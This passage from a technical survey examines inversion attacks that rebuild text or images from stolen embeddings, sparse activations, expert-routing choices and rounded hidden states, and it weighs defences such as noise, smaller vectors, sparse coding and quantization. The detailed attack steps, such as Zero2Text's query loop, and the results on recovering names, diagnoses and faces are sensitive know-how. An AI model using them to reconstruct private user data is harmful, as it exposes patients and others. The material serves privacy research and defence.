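The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and decodes the result. Chen and colleagues score the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46, depending on the encoder. The decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so translating the stolen vectors with W loses fairly little. Vec2Text scored below 20 when trained on the same 1,000 pairs.

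Chen and colleagues also say that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a score of about 10. This is an overstatement. With one pair the inverse in the formula does not exist, and the usual substitute (the pseudo-inverse) gives

W = e_Vᵀ e_A / ‖e_V‖²

where e_V and e_A are the two embeddings of the one leaked text, written as rows. This matrix turns every stolen vector into a multiple of e_A, so the decoder learns just one number about the target. Random vectors already scored 7.

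Two other attacks need no pairs at all. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, ZSInvert has a general-purpose language model write a rough candidate and then paraphrase and correct it repeatedly, guided by how close each version's embedding is to the target. The same language model works against any encoder that the attacker can query. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, build the text one token at a time and use a translation matrix to save queries:

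1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens for each partial text.
2. The attacker embeds the candidates with a local encoder and translates the results into the victim's space with the current matrix.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's encoder and refits the matrix to the answers.
4. A combined score, based on how plausible the language model finds each candidate and how close its embedding is to the target, selects the ten best partial texts for the next round.

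Zero2Text needs about 2,180 queries per text, but most are very short, so they total about 13,900 tokens. At the 2023 price, this would cost roughly a seventh of a cent per text. On embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it scored about 26 on ROUGE-L for both web passages and medical abstracts.

Kim and colleagues stress that Zero2Text doesn't depend on the subject of the text, but ALGEN clearly does. ALGEN's score against text-embedding-3-large was 41 when Chen and colleagues took the leaked pairs and the targets from the same dataset, and 15 when Kim and colleagues took them from different datasets. Kim and colleagues also report a 6.4-fold advantage over Vec2Text on one measure, but that comparison is much less fair because they trained Vec2Text on 1,000 pairs instead of the usual millions.

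Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, goes back to collecting pairs, using 2 million, but doesn't need to query the encoder during the attack. The network starts with a blank at every position, fills them all in at once and revises the whole text over eight passes. The stolen embedding steers the network by adjusting the scale and shift in its LayerNorm operations. On 32-token texts, Xiao recovered 81.3% of tokens from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an average of about six wrong tokens per text, and between 75% and 79% from two other encoders. A company that cuts off access to its encoder after discovering a theft would stop Vec2Text and Zero2Text, but not an attacker who has already trained this network.

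| Attack | Pairs from the victim's encoder | Queries during the attack | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text (2023) | about 5 million | thousands per text | 92% of 32-token texts exact |
| TEIA (2024) | about 8,000 | none | ROUGE-L 22 |
| ALGEN (2025) | up to 1,000 | none | ROUGE-L 38–46 |
| ZSInvert (2025) | none | yes | approximate text |
| Zero2Text (2026) | none | about 2,180 per text | ROUGE-L about 26 |
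| Masked diffusion (2026) | 2 million | none | 81% of tokens in 32-token texts |

The results come from different texts and encoders, so small differences between rows mean little. But the attacks that recover most of the wording train on millions of pairs, and those that avoid this usually recover only the subject and some phrases.

### Current commercial encoders

The 47.4% of health-related prompts that Elaasar and Lopes recovered from text-embedding-3-small came from a Vec2Text attack, which they also trained against GTR-base and another commercial encoder, mistral-embed. They tested each on five kinds of short text, with 800 samples per kind. The percentages of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and stray whitespace, were:

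| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Elaasar and Lopes warn against reading the first row as a result about medical records. The health-related texts are prompts that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom". Many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes also warn against ranking the encoders, because they trained only one kind of attack, once per encoder, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

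The experiments had no control that ran the attack without the right embedding, so they can't show how much of the recovered text came from the vector and how much the language model would have produced anyway. This gap matters more for partial similarity than for exact matches, because a language model can predict how a health question usually begins but needs the vector to identify which disease the user asked about.

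The percentages are also lower bounds, and a more thorough attack would probably recover more, although nobody has measured how much. Elaasar and Lopes used five rounds of correction without beam search, whereas the original 92% result used fifty rounds with beam search. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and the released model trained at that length did badly on shorter passages in tests by Seputis and Langerak.

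### Making the vector smaller

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether a narrower bottleneck protects the text. They trained two versions of a search encoder called DPR, one that outputs 768 numbers and one with an extra layer that reduces the output to 256, and trained a new Vec2Text attack against each. The smaller vector cut BLEU from 79.2 to 28.0 and exact recovery from 43.0% to 5.9%. Search accuracy barely changed. The ten closest passages contained an answer to 74.8% of questions with the larger vector and 73.1% with the smaller one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

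That trade-off is good for an operator worried about this attack, but it is weaker evidence that the missing text is gone. At 32 bits each, 256 numbers hold 8,192 bits, about 17 times what a random 32-token passage requires, so the number of possible codes can't explain the drop. The extra layer may have discarded details that search does not need, or stored them in a form that is harder for Vec2Text to decode, and testing one attack can't show which.

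Other encoders in the same study show how little the size alone determines. All of these return 768 numbers:

| Encoder | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Answer in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first-token vector | 47.9 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| BERT, average of all tokens | 86.9 | 51.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, first-token vector | 79.2 | 43.0 | 74.8 |
| SimLM, first-token vector | 94.4 | 64.4 | 30.4 |
| SimLM, trained further for search | 94.7 | 63.1 | 75.0 |

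The first two rows use the same network with the same weights. Averaging its token vectors instead of keeping only the first one raises exact recovery from 11.7% to 51.6%. Averaging helps the attacker here even though many different sets of vectors can have the same average, probably because every token contributes directly to the result.

SimLM is the clearest evidence that a narrow bottleneck doesn't necessarily prevent recovery. In its bottleneck pre-training, a deliberately weak decoder has to restore missing or altered words with the help of a single vector from the encoder, so the encoder learns to pack as much of the passage as possible into that vector. Zhuang and colleagues point out that this task is nearly the same as Vec2Text's. This pre-training made text easier to recover. After further training for search, SimLM found answers about as often as DPR, but Vec2Text exactly recovered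 63.1% of the texts SimLM had embedded, compared with 43.0% for DPR.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because Zhuang and colleagues report a BLEU of 79.2 for the undefended DPR encoder in this experiment and 85.3 in their tests of noise.

### Adding noise

An operator can also disturb each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every entry:

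φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε, where ε ~ N(0, 1)

With λ = 0.01, search quality with GTR-base fell by about 2%, while the attack's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and Langerak found the same pattern on five datasets.

But this much noise need not destroy the information. Suppose that embeddings have 768 entries and length 1, and that an attacker must choose between two candidate texts whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.99, like the second guess about Nabo Gass and the true sentence. The two embeddings are about 0.14 apart. The noise has a total length of about 0.28, but it spreads over 768 directions, and only the part along the line between the candidates can make the attacker choose wrongly. That part has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the chance that it exceeds the required 0.07 is less than one in a trillion. An attacker who had both candidates would therefore almost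 certainly pick the right one, even though Vec2Text, whose corrector learned from clean embeddings, mostly fails to produce it. With λ = 0.1, the attacker would choose wrongly about a quarter of the time, and would be truly uncertain if there were many candidates.

Zhuang and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to noise added to the embeddings. They used DPR embeddings, which are not scaled to length 1 and tolerate more noise. Adding noise with λ = 0.1 reduced the ordinary attack's BLEU from 85.3 to 12.7. Retraining Vec2Text on noisy embeddings raised BLEU to 21.0 and exact recovery from zero to 0.7%. Top-ten search accuracy was 73.0% with the noise, compared with 74.8% without it.

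Zhuang and colleagues conclude that noise remains an effective defence, and it was effective against exact reconstruction by Vec2Text. But the retrained attack performed poorly even on clean embeddings, scoring 27.2 where the ordinary attack scored 85.3. Part of the remaining protection may therefore come from unsuccessful retraining rather than from the noise. The retrained attack also scored 55 out of 100 on word overlap, so it still recovered a good part of the vocabulary.

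Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on embeddings with noise calibrated for differential privacy. The noise's formal privacy guarantee is separate from its effect on any one attack. The strongest setting cut ROUGE-L from 25.6 to just under 14, while milder settings cut it by only a few points. They conclude that such defences fail. Their comparison measures reconstruction but not search, so it can't show whether search would still be usable with enough noise to hinder the attack.

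Zhuang and colleagues multiplied every embedding by a secret constant, −2.6, and BLEU fell from 85.3 to 1.1, the largest drop in any of these experiments, even though the multiplication removes no information. They propose that embedding services give each customer a secret transformation like this. An adaptive attacker could undo the multiplication by rescaling the vectors to their usual average length and trying both signs. A secret matrix would be harder to guess, but ALGEN estimates that kind of linear relation from leaked pairs.

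### Recovering the meaning or a single fact

Whether a partial reconstruction matters depends on the secret. A password with one wrong character is useless to a thief, so exact match is the right measure for passwords. But a badly garbled sentence can still reveal a patient's name or illness. When Morris and colleagues attacked clinical notes with the inverter alone, they recovered no note exactly, but they did recover 40% of first names and 11% of full names. The complete attack recovered 89% of full names.

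Nearly correct reconstructions can also mislead. In one note, the full attack turned the surname Arntson into Arpson. Zero2Text reconstructed a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, with the correct name and purpose, but added a claim that it is the most widely used protocol in the industry. The language model behind an attack fills gaps with plausible text, so an attacker who can't reach a cosine of 1 has no direct way to tell which details came from the embedding.

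Average scores also don't show which words are recovered. In the clinical notes, Vec2Text was best at recovering general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" and worst at specific terms such as "hypoxic". The hidden-state search by Słowikowski and Majewski instead lost common words and kept technical ones. Elaasar and Lopes report that reconstructions of prose scored above 87 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in context, but they did not count how many names, numbers or diagnoses were right, so we can't tell from the score how often any of these were recovered.

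An attacker who wants to answer a single known question may not need to reconstruct any text. Search embeds a query and finds the stored vectors closest to it, and a thief with access to the encoder can do the same with stolen vectors. Embedding "the patient has diabetes" and ranking the stolen notes by similarity would bring many of the relevant ones to the top, though it might confuse a diagnosis with a negative test. Operators would want the 256-number embeddings or the noisy ones because both kept nearly all of their search accuracy, but that accuracy also leaves this attack almost as effective as before unless the operator prevents the thief from embedding queries.

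## What sparse activations still reveal

An operator can also shrink a representation by setting most of its entries to zero. Designers who split a network between a user's device and a server like this option because a vector with few nonzero entries takes little bandwidth to send. Sparsity also seems to protect privacy, since the server receives fewer numbers about the input.

Networks produce sparse vectors in several ways. ReLU zeroes every negative entry, so the number of zeros varies by input. Top-k selection keeps the k entries of largest magnitude and zeroes the rest, so the number of entries kept is fixed. L1 methods add a penalty λ Σ|zᵢ| to the objective being minimized, and a larger λ pushes more entries to exactly zero. Applied to the vector (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7, 0.4), ReLU gives (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.4) and top-2 selection gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0). In the simplest case, an L1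 penalty with λ = 0.3 moves each entry toward zero by 0.3, stopping if it reaches zero, which gives (0.6, 0, 0, −0.4, 0.1).

### Counting the positions

The server can't use the values 0.9 and −0.7 unless it also knows where they belong. The positions of the nonzero entries, the vector's support, are therefore part of the message. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k positions out of m, so the support can carry up to

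log₂ C(m, k) bits

before anyone counts a single value. In one experiment, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Communication for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification*, kept 3 of 128 entries. That allows 341,376 different supports, or about 18 bits, which is more than enough to give each of the 60,000 images in their dataset a support of its own. A sparse autoencoder that activates 64 of 16,384 features has room for about 600 bits at every token position, while naming one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes fewer than 16.

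Like every capacity argument, this gives only an upper bound, and experiments are needed to measure how much of that capacity a real network uses. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) reports an experiment in which the attacker sees only positions.

The attack targeted gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 24 layers contains 32 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks four of them to process each token. The attacker learns which four experts each layer's router picked, but not their order, their scores or any activations. Someone who hosts part of a distributed model could see these choices directly, and researchers had already inferred them from a graphics chip's performance counters.

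One layer's selection of 4 experts from 32 carries at most log₂ C(32, 4) ≈ 15.1 bits, so 24 layers carry at most 363 bits per token. The router selects some combinations more often than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates of the entropy of each layer's selections add up to 206 bits. The real total is lower still because the selections in different layers are correlated, but identifying a token from this model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits.

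Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text to recover tokens from a model's expert choices, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler decoder that looked at each token's experts separately recovered 63.1%, so neighbouring tokens helped considerably. Replacing some expert choices with random ones lowered the accuracy but did not stop the attack. The decoder was trained and tested on the same model, using expert choices from all 24 layers, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with a partial trace or an unfamiliar model.

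### Recovering a sparse vector from few measurements

Suppose a defender hides the positions of the nonzero entries in a sparse vector f by multiplying f, which has d entries, by a matrix W and publishing only the m numbers h = Wf, with m much smaller than d. Infinitely many vectors fit h, but if the attacker knows that f has at most k nonzero entries, there may be only one candidate left. Compressed sensing is the study of when this happens and how to find that candidate.

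The standard method, basis pursuit, picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit:

minimize ‖f′‖₁ subject to Wf′ = h

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), basis pursuit exactly recovers every k-sparse vector of length d from a number of measurements proportional to k log(d/k), given a suitable measurement matrix W. For 64 active entries out of 16,384, k log(d/k) is about 355, so a modest multiple of 355 measurements are enough to recover all 16,384 entries.

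The usual condition on W is the restricted isometry property, which requires W to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector:

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖² for all v with at most 2k nonzero entries

The condition uses 2k because two vectors f and f′ with k nonzero entries each can differ in up to 2k entries. When δ is below 1, W cannot map a nonzero difference to zero, so it maps different f and f′ to different outputs. Basis pursuit needs a smaller δ, which suitable random matrices provide.

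Shi and colleagues also describe a matrix that fails, which assigns three features to three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active gives the same h as an input with none, and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most one feature is active at a time, different inputs always give different values of h.

Recovery also depends on the decoder. For a single linear map to read back every combination of k active features, the representation's width must grow almost with k², whereas for basis pursuit, a sparse solver, it must grow almost in proportion to k. A linear probe can therefore fail on a representation from which a sparse solver recovers all the active features.

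These theorems assume a sparse vector and a known matrix. They don't directly cover recovering a photograph from a trained network's intermediate activations, and Shi and colleagues warn that one has to check the condition on W before applying the guarantee to a trained model. Under these assumptions, though, sparsity helps the attacker rather than protecting the information, since the attacker can recover the signal from so few numbers only because it is sparse.

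### A network built from sparse codes

Sparsity still has some merit as a defence because top-k selection can destroy information. Two activations that differ only in their small entries become identical after selection. If the small entries hold incidental detail and the large ones hold what the task needs, selection keeps that detail from an attacker with little loss of accuracy.

Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, developed this idea into a network design called SCA. Its sparse layers turn an input X (the image or the previous layer's output) into a code R by solving

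minimize ½‖X − R ⊛ Ω‖² + λ‖R‖₁ over R

where Ω is a learned dictionary of small patterns and R ⊛ Ω is the picture that results from placing those patterns where R indicates. The units of the code compete, with similar patterns suppressing one another, until only those that best explain the input stay active. The first term rewards the code for preserving X, so any protection has to come from the penalty, and λ sets how much detail the code gives up.

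SCA has a sparse layer directly after the image, followed by a dense layer, a second sparse layer, and several ordinary linear layers. Dibbo and colleagues added the second sparse layer to stop the later layers from learning to rebuild what the first sparse layer dropped. They argue that even a perfect attacker could then recover only a simplified image.

They tested the design on five image datasets against three attackers:

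- The Plug-&-Play attacker has an image generator and adjusts its output until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The aim is to reveal what the training images of that class looked like.
- The end-to-end attacker sees the raw outputs of the last hidden layer and has real training images, and trains a network to turn such outputs back into images.
- The split-network attacker does the same with the outputs of the first linear layer.

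The nine baselines were an undefended network, Gaussian noise, Laplace noise, two methods that add generated images to the training set, two penalties on the dependence between inputs and representations, differentially private training, and a network with a single standard sparse layer.

Dibbo and colleagues scored the reconstructions with PSNR, which measures pixel error in decibels; SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1; and FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Their abstract reports that SCA degraded reconstructions by factors of 1.1 to 18.3 compared with the other defences. The body of the paper gives 1.1 to 11.7 for PSNR and FID, and 1.1 to 720 for SSIM. The results for the undefended network and for SCA at its sparsest main setting (λ = 0.5) were:

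| Images and attacker | PSNR | SSIM | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, Plug-&-Play | 11.35 → 9.40 | 0.718 → 0.440 | 77.9% → 72.3% |
| CelebA faces, end-to-end | 16.26 → 12.42 | 0.262 → 0.001 | 77.3% → 74.1% |
| CelebA faces, split | 16.49 → 14.71 | 0.302 → 0.003 | 76.6% → 73.9% |
| Medical images, Plug-&-Play | 22.04 → 20.06 | 0.396 → 0.055 | 99.8% → 88.1% |
| Medical images, end-to-end | 31.48 → 12.04 | 0.935 → 0.003 | 99.8% → 88.1% |
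| Medical images, split | 23.47 → 12.27 | 0.776 → 0.001 | 99.3% → 90.9% |

The factors are a poor summary of this table. The 720 comes from dividing one defence's SSIM of 0.720 by SCA's 0.001, and with a denominator that close to zero, a tiny change in SCA's score would change the ratio greatly. Decibels are logarithmic, so dividing one PSNR by another understates the change. The fall from 31.48 to 12.04 is a factor of 2.6 in PSNR but an almost 90-fold increase in squared pixel error.

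Dibbo and colleagues partly adapted the end-to-end and split-network attacks to the defence by training the inverting network on each defended model's outputs. But those outputs come from linear layers after the sparse codes. They did not train an attack on the sparse codes themselves, which someone would have after intercepting R. The Plug-&-Play attack followed its published method except for a newer image generator.

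None of the three scores measures whether an attacker can tell a person's sex, age or illness. Dibbo and colleagues show three CelebA faces whose SCA reconstructions differ from the originals in features such as race, gender or age, but three examples are too few to estimate how often this happens. At least one attribute, the class that the network predicts, certainly survives. The network's last layer computes that class from the same hidden outputs that the end-to-end attacker sees, and it is correct for 74% of the faces and 88% of the medical images.

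The same reasoning applies to their explanation of why SCA works. They plotted the features of handwritten digits in two dimensions and found that the classes no longer formed clusters after two sparse layers. They say this makes it harder for an attacker to home in on an example. But SCA still classified about 98% of the digits correctly, so the features still contained the class even though the plot showed no clusters.

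### Three numbers out of 128

Zheng and colleagues sparsified much more heavily, mainly to save bandwidth in split learning, where one party has the inputs and runs the first part of the network, and another has the labels and runs the rest. Ordinary top-k selection tends to keep picking the same few neurons, leaving the others untrained. Their method, randomized top-k, occasionally picks a neuron outside the top k during training. With 3 of 128 values kept, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 62.2% to 65.3%, compared with 67.2% for the uncompressed network.

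To test privacy, Zheng and colleagues trained a generator network for 1,000 epochs to turn the transmitted vectors into images, then tried it on new photographs. The reconstructions were very blurred, and their squared error was higher than for ordinary top-k and much higher than for the uncompressed network. The researchers conclude that the reconstructions contain little information about the original input.

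This attacker trained on sparse vectors, including the positions of the nonzero entries, which makes the test better than many, but its weakness is the use of squared error. A network that minimizes squared error averages the plausible images when it is uncertain, so it produces a blur when the vector reveals what the picture shows but not the exact pose or background. The receiving party could still identify the right class out of 100 for 65% of the photographs, compared with 1% by guessing. The class itself may be the information that needs protecting in a medical scan or a photograph of a person.

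The word "randomized" could also mislead an operator, because the randomness stops when training ends. In use, the network always sends the true top three entries, so their selection is not random to an attacker. The randomness during training improved accuracy by making the network use its neurons more evenly, which can also let the positions carry more information.

### Sending the positions without the values

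Earlier defences focused on the activation values and treated their positions as side information the server needs for decoding. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) tested whether this was safe by attacking the values and positions separately.

They split ResNet-18, a common image classifier, after its second block of layers. For the 64-pixel photographs of TinyImageNet, the activation at that point has 8,192 entries, arranged as 128 channels on an 8-by-8 grid. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and the grid records where in the picture it occurs. Top-k selection at 95% sparsity keeps 409 entries. Hoefler and colleagues then prepared several versions of the message:

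- The positions-only version has a 1 at each of the 409 chosen positions and a 0 elsewhere.
- In the opposite version, the 409 real values sit at random positions, drawn afresh for each image.
- As controls, they shuffled the true positions in blocks or replaced them with random ones, and again sent no values.

Hoefler and colleagues attacked every version in two ways. The first attacker is a white-box auditor that has the network but no images. It starts from a grey picture and adjusts the pixels until the network's activation matches the message. If the message lists entries without their values, the auditor pushes the listed entries up and the strongest unlisted ones down. The second attacker is a server with images similar to the client's. It runs them through the client's part of the network, turns the results into messages and trains a decoder to reconstruct the images from those messages.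 They trained a separate decoder for each version, so this attack is adapted to what the client sends.

The table gives SSIM for both attackers on TinyImageNet and for the trained decoder on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces. The last column is the share of reconstructed faces that a face-recognition system matched to the right person.

| Message | TinyImageNet, auditor | TinyImageNet, decoder | FaceScrub, decoder | Right person (%) |
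|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.436 | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4 |
| Top-k, values and positions | 0.213 | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9 |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5 |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 0.061 | 0.295 | 0.501 | 1.1 |
| Values at random positions | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1 |
| Random positions, no values | 0.036 | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6 |

Deleting every value from the top-k message barely affected the trained decoder's attack. Removing the positions while keeping every value reduced the attack to the level of random noise. The honest server could also use the positions alone. Without retraining, it classified 49.8% of the TinyImageNet pictures correctly from zeros and ones marking the positions, compared with 52.2% from the complete message.

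A decoder designed for grids might be bad at reading a jumbled set of values, so Hoefler and colleagues also built two attackers that ignore order, with at least nine times as many parameters. The better of the two reached an SSIM of 0.144, about the same as ignoring the message and submitting the average image (0.145).

The positions reveal so much because each one specifies both a pattern and a place. A list of 409 positions shows which patterns appear most strongly and where, and the values add only how strongly. Hoefler and colleagues confirmed that the attack needs both parts. SSIM fell to 0.136 when they mixed up only the channels and to 0.132 when they mixed up only the places. They also cite one-bit compressed sensing as a precedent, since it recovers signals from measurements that keep only a sign.

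Positions alone came close to the full top-k message at all four depths tested and in four different networks. They also came close when top-k kept the same number of entries in every channel, so that the choice of channels carried no information. In that test, positions gave 0.368 and the full message 0.392.

### What the auditor missed

Judged by the white-box auditor alone, the positions would have looked safe. On faces, the auditor's reconstructions from positions scored 0.076, while the trained decoder's scored 0.751 on the same messages. Shuffling the positions raised the auditor's score to 0.161, though shuffling can only remove information about the face. The auditor's method therefore limited its score, and Hoefler and colleagues expect that stronger versions could narrow the gap.

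They also report that a decoder trained on only 100 images already beats the auditor, scoring 0.173 against 0.059 on TinyImageNet. But guessing the average image every time scores 0.145, so that decoder had learned very little, and the auditor did worse than a guess made without the message. With 100,000 training images, the decoder scored 0.414. A decoder trained on some classes did just as well on others, so the training images don't have to show the same kinds of objects.

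The average-image score also casts doubt on SCA's most impressive results. The end-to-end and split-network attackers had real training images, so they could always have submitted the average of those images. Nobody reported how the average image would score on CelebA or the medical images, but it would probably score well above the 0.001 to 0.003 recorded for SCA. Scores that low suggest that the inverting network failed to train properly on SCA's outputs, and a better attack might recover more.

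### Recognizing faces

Hoefler and colleagues tested identification by comparing each reconstructed face with a gallery containing one different photograph of each of 211 people. A random guess would be right 0.47% of the time. When the decoder used only the positions, the correct person ranked first for 24.5% of the faces and in the top five for 49.5%. The decoder might have memorized these people from its training images, so the team repeated the test with people who were not in those images. The correct person still ranked first for 20.8% of the faces, about 44 times the chance rate.

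Sparsification did help here, cutting correct identifications from 38.4% to about 25%, a reduction of a third, while SSIM fell by only a tenth. The gap between the two scores was even larger with shuffled positions, where SSIM was still 0.501 but almost nobody was correctly identified. An operator who measured only image similarity would have misjudged the risk in both cases.

The values also revealed some information about identity. When they were placed at random positions, the correct person ranked in the top five for 11.6% of the faces, nearly five times the chance rate of 2.4%. Hoefler and colleagues call this a small residual signal. They did not test attributes such as age or sex, which an attacker might infer from a face too blurred to identify.

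### Leakage as sparsity increases

Hoefler and colleagues also measured how the leakage changes as the message shrinks. If a fraction ρ of the entries survives and each value takes b bits, the message costs about

H₂(ρ) + ρb bits per entry, where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the positions, and the second is the number needed for the values. At 95% sparsity with 16-bit values, the positions take about 0.29 bits per entry and the values take 0.80. The positions make up about a quarter of the message, but almost all of the reconstruction depends on them.

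| Message (TinyImageNet) | Bits per entry | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 16 | 0.559 |
| 95% sparse, values and positions | 1.09 | 0.435 |
| 95% sparse, positions only | 0.29 | 0.428 |
| 98% sparse, positions only | 0.14 | 0.349 |
| Average image, no message | 0 | 0.145 |

Sending positions at 95% sparsity instead of the full activation makes the message about 56 times smaller, but the attacker keeps roughly two thirds of the advantage over the average image. Raising the sparsity to 98% halves the message size and still leaves about half of the original advantage. SSIM measures these fractions only roughly, but leakage clearly falls far more slowly than the amount of data sent.

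Sparsity also seems to offer little protection when the messages compared are about equally useful to the server. Among messages that gave the server 44 to 46% accuracy, positions alone scored 0.481, values with positions scored 0.499, and a full activation rounded to 4 bits scored 0.538.

Low accuracy at the server does not imply low leakage, because a decoder trained on the sparse messages can exploit information that the server does not use. Hoefler and colleagues kept the server's network unchanged, so its accuracy shows how much information an unmodified server can use.

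### Hiding the positions

Hoefler and colleagues tried two simple remedies that make the positions independent of the input. Choosing new random positions for every image stopped nearly all of the reconstruction, but reduced the server's accuracy from 52.2% to 16.2%. Using the same positions for every image means the positions themselves reveal nothing, but the values at those positions then leak information because a decoder can learn what each one means. The fixed positions also gave the unmodified server only 11% accuracy, compared with 44% for input-dependent positions that used about a seventh as many bits. A server retrained for the fixed positions might do better.

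The server is the attacker in this setting, and whatever lets it interpret the message for classification also lets it train a decoder. Encrypting the positions would keep out an eavesdropper but not the server. An earlier proposal by the same researchers gives the positions and the values separate privacy budgets, which at least treats both as sensitive.

### Later attacks

Nobody appears to have published an attack aimed at SCA, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on related defences. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) introduces FIA-Flow, which uses a pretrained image generator to rebuild pictures from the intermediate features of split networks. FIA-Flow still recovered images from a network protected by DISCO, which suppresses some of the features, even though the attack had no access to the details of the defence. DISCO relies on the same assumption as SCA, that withholding part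 of the activation hides the input, but it is not a sparse-coding method.

Breuer, one of the designers of SCA, has since helped show how easily a standard test can overstate privacy. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made two simple changes to the Plug-&-Play attack, replacing its loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold. They measured how often a separate classifier recognized the targeted person in the reconstructed face. On FaceScrub, the changes raised this rate by factors of 1.16 to 6.59 for the practical defences and ordinary training methods they tested. For one defence, NegLS, the rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

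Their tests did not include SCA, but they did include the two dependence penalties among SCA's baselines. The stronger attack recovered more from both (59.0% instead of 39.1% for one, 87.6% instead of 75.4% for the other). Dibbo and colleagues used the standard version of the attack, so their Plug-&-Play scores may understate the leakage from SCA too.

Even a recognition rate depends on the classifier used to measure it. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and with one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. For one target network, the ordinary classifier recognized 43.0% of the faces and the resistant one 90.1%. Hoefler and colleagues used a single face-recognition system, so another system might give a higher or lower rate.

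Smith and colleagues also found that networks more resistant to adversarial examples generally leak more about their training images. Dibbo and colleagues took their basic sparse layer from earlier work that used it to make classifiers more resistant to such examples. If the relationship extends to sparse-coding networks, SCA could be easier to invert than its published scores suggest. Testing this would require the adapted Plug-&-Play attack and a decoder trained directly on SCA's sparse codes and scored on identity and other attributes as well as image quality.

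## What rounding and codebooks remove

Rounding activations to 4 bits did little to stop the image attack by Hoefler and colleagues. But rounding leaves only a finite set of possible codes, so a coarse enough grid must merge some inputs, and no attacker can then tell them apart. The simplest version rounds every number x to the nearest multiple of a step size δ:

Q(x) = δ · round(x / δ)

Rounding with a step of 0.5 turns both 1.3 and 1.6 into 1.5. Whether this protects an input from recovery depends on how large the step is compared with the distance between that input's vector and the vectors of other possible inputs.

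The effect of rounding also depends on what the operator rounds. Rounding a model's weights makes the model smaller and slightly changes the function it computes, but its hidden states can still be high-precision numbers. Rounding hidden states or stored embeddings reduces the precision of the vectors an attacker might steal.

### Rounded weights

The injectivity theorem requires weights from a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover models with rounded weights. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore repeated their collision search on models with weights rounded to 8-bit integers (INT8) or 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4). They found no collisions. The smallest distances between last-layer states were:

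| Model | Unrounded | INT8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

Nikolaou and colleagues report that rounding more than doubles the smallest distance between prompts. It did so in all three INT8 models, but in only one FP4 model, Phi-4-mini. Even the larger increases are weak evidence that rounding separates prompts better, because the smallest distance can differ by a factor of two between tests without any rounding. For unrounded Llama, it was 0.620 in their main search and 1.274 in the rounding test.

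SIPIT, a token-by-token attack, also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts tested on FP4 versions of Mistral and Llama. It averaged 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral and 549 seconds on Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large, and tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. The SIPIT paper presents this as evidence that the attack tolerates rounding noise, but an attacker who runs the same rounded model faces none, because the correct tokens reproduce the stolen states. Someone with only the original weights would face a harder task, since every computed state would be slightly off.

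### Rounded hidden states

Von Strauss left the weights alone and rounded the stored states. For each layer, he found the largest absolute value R of any entry and spread the available levels evenly between −R and R. With b bits per entry, the step is

δ = 2R / (2^b − 1)

At 8 bits, no two prompts shared a state. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

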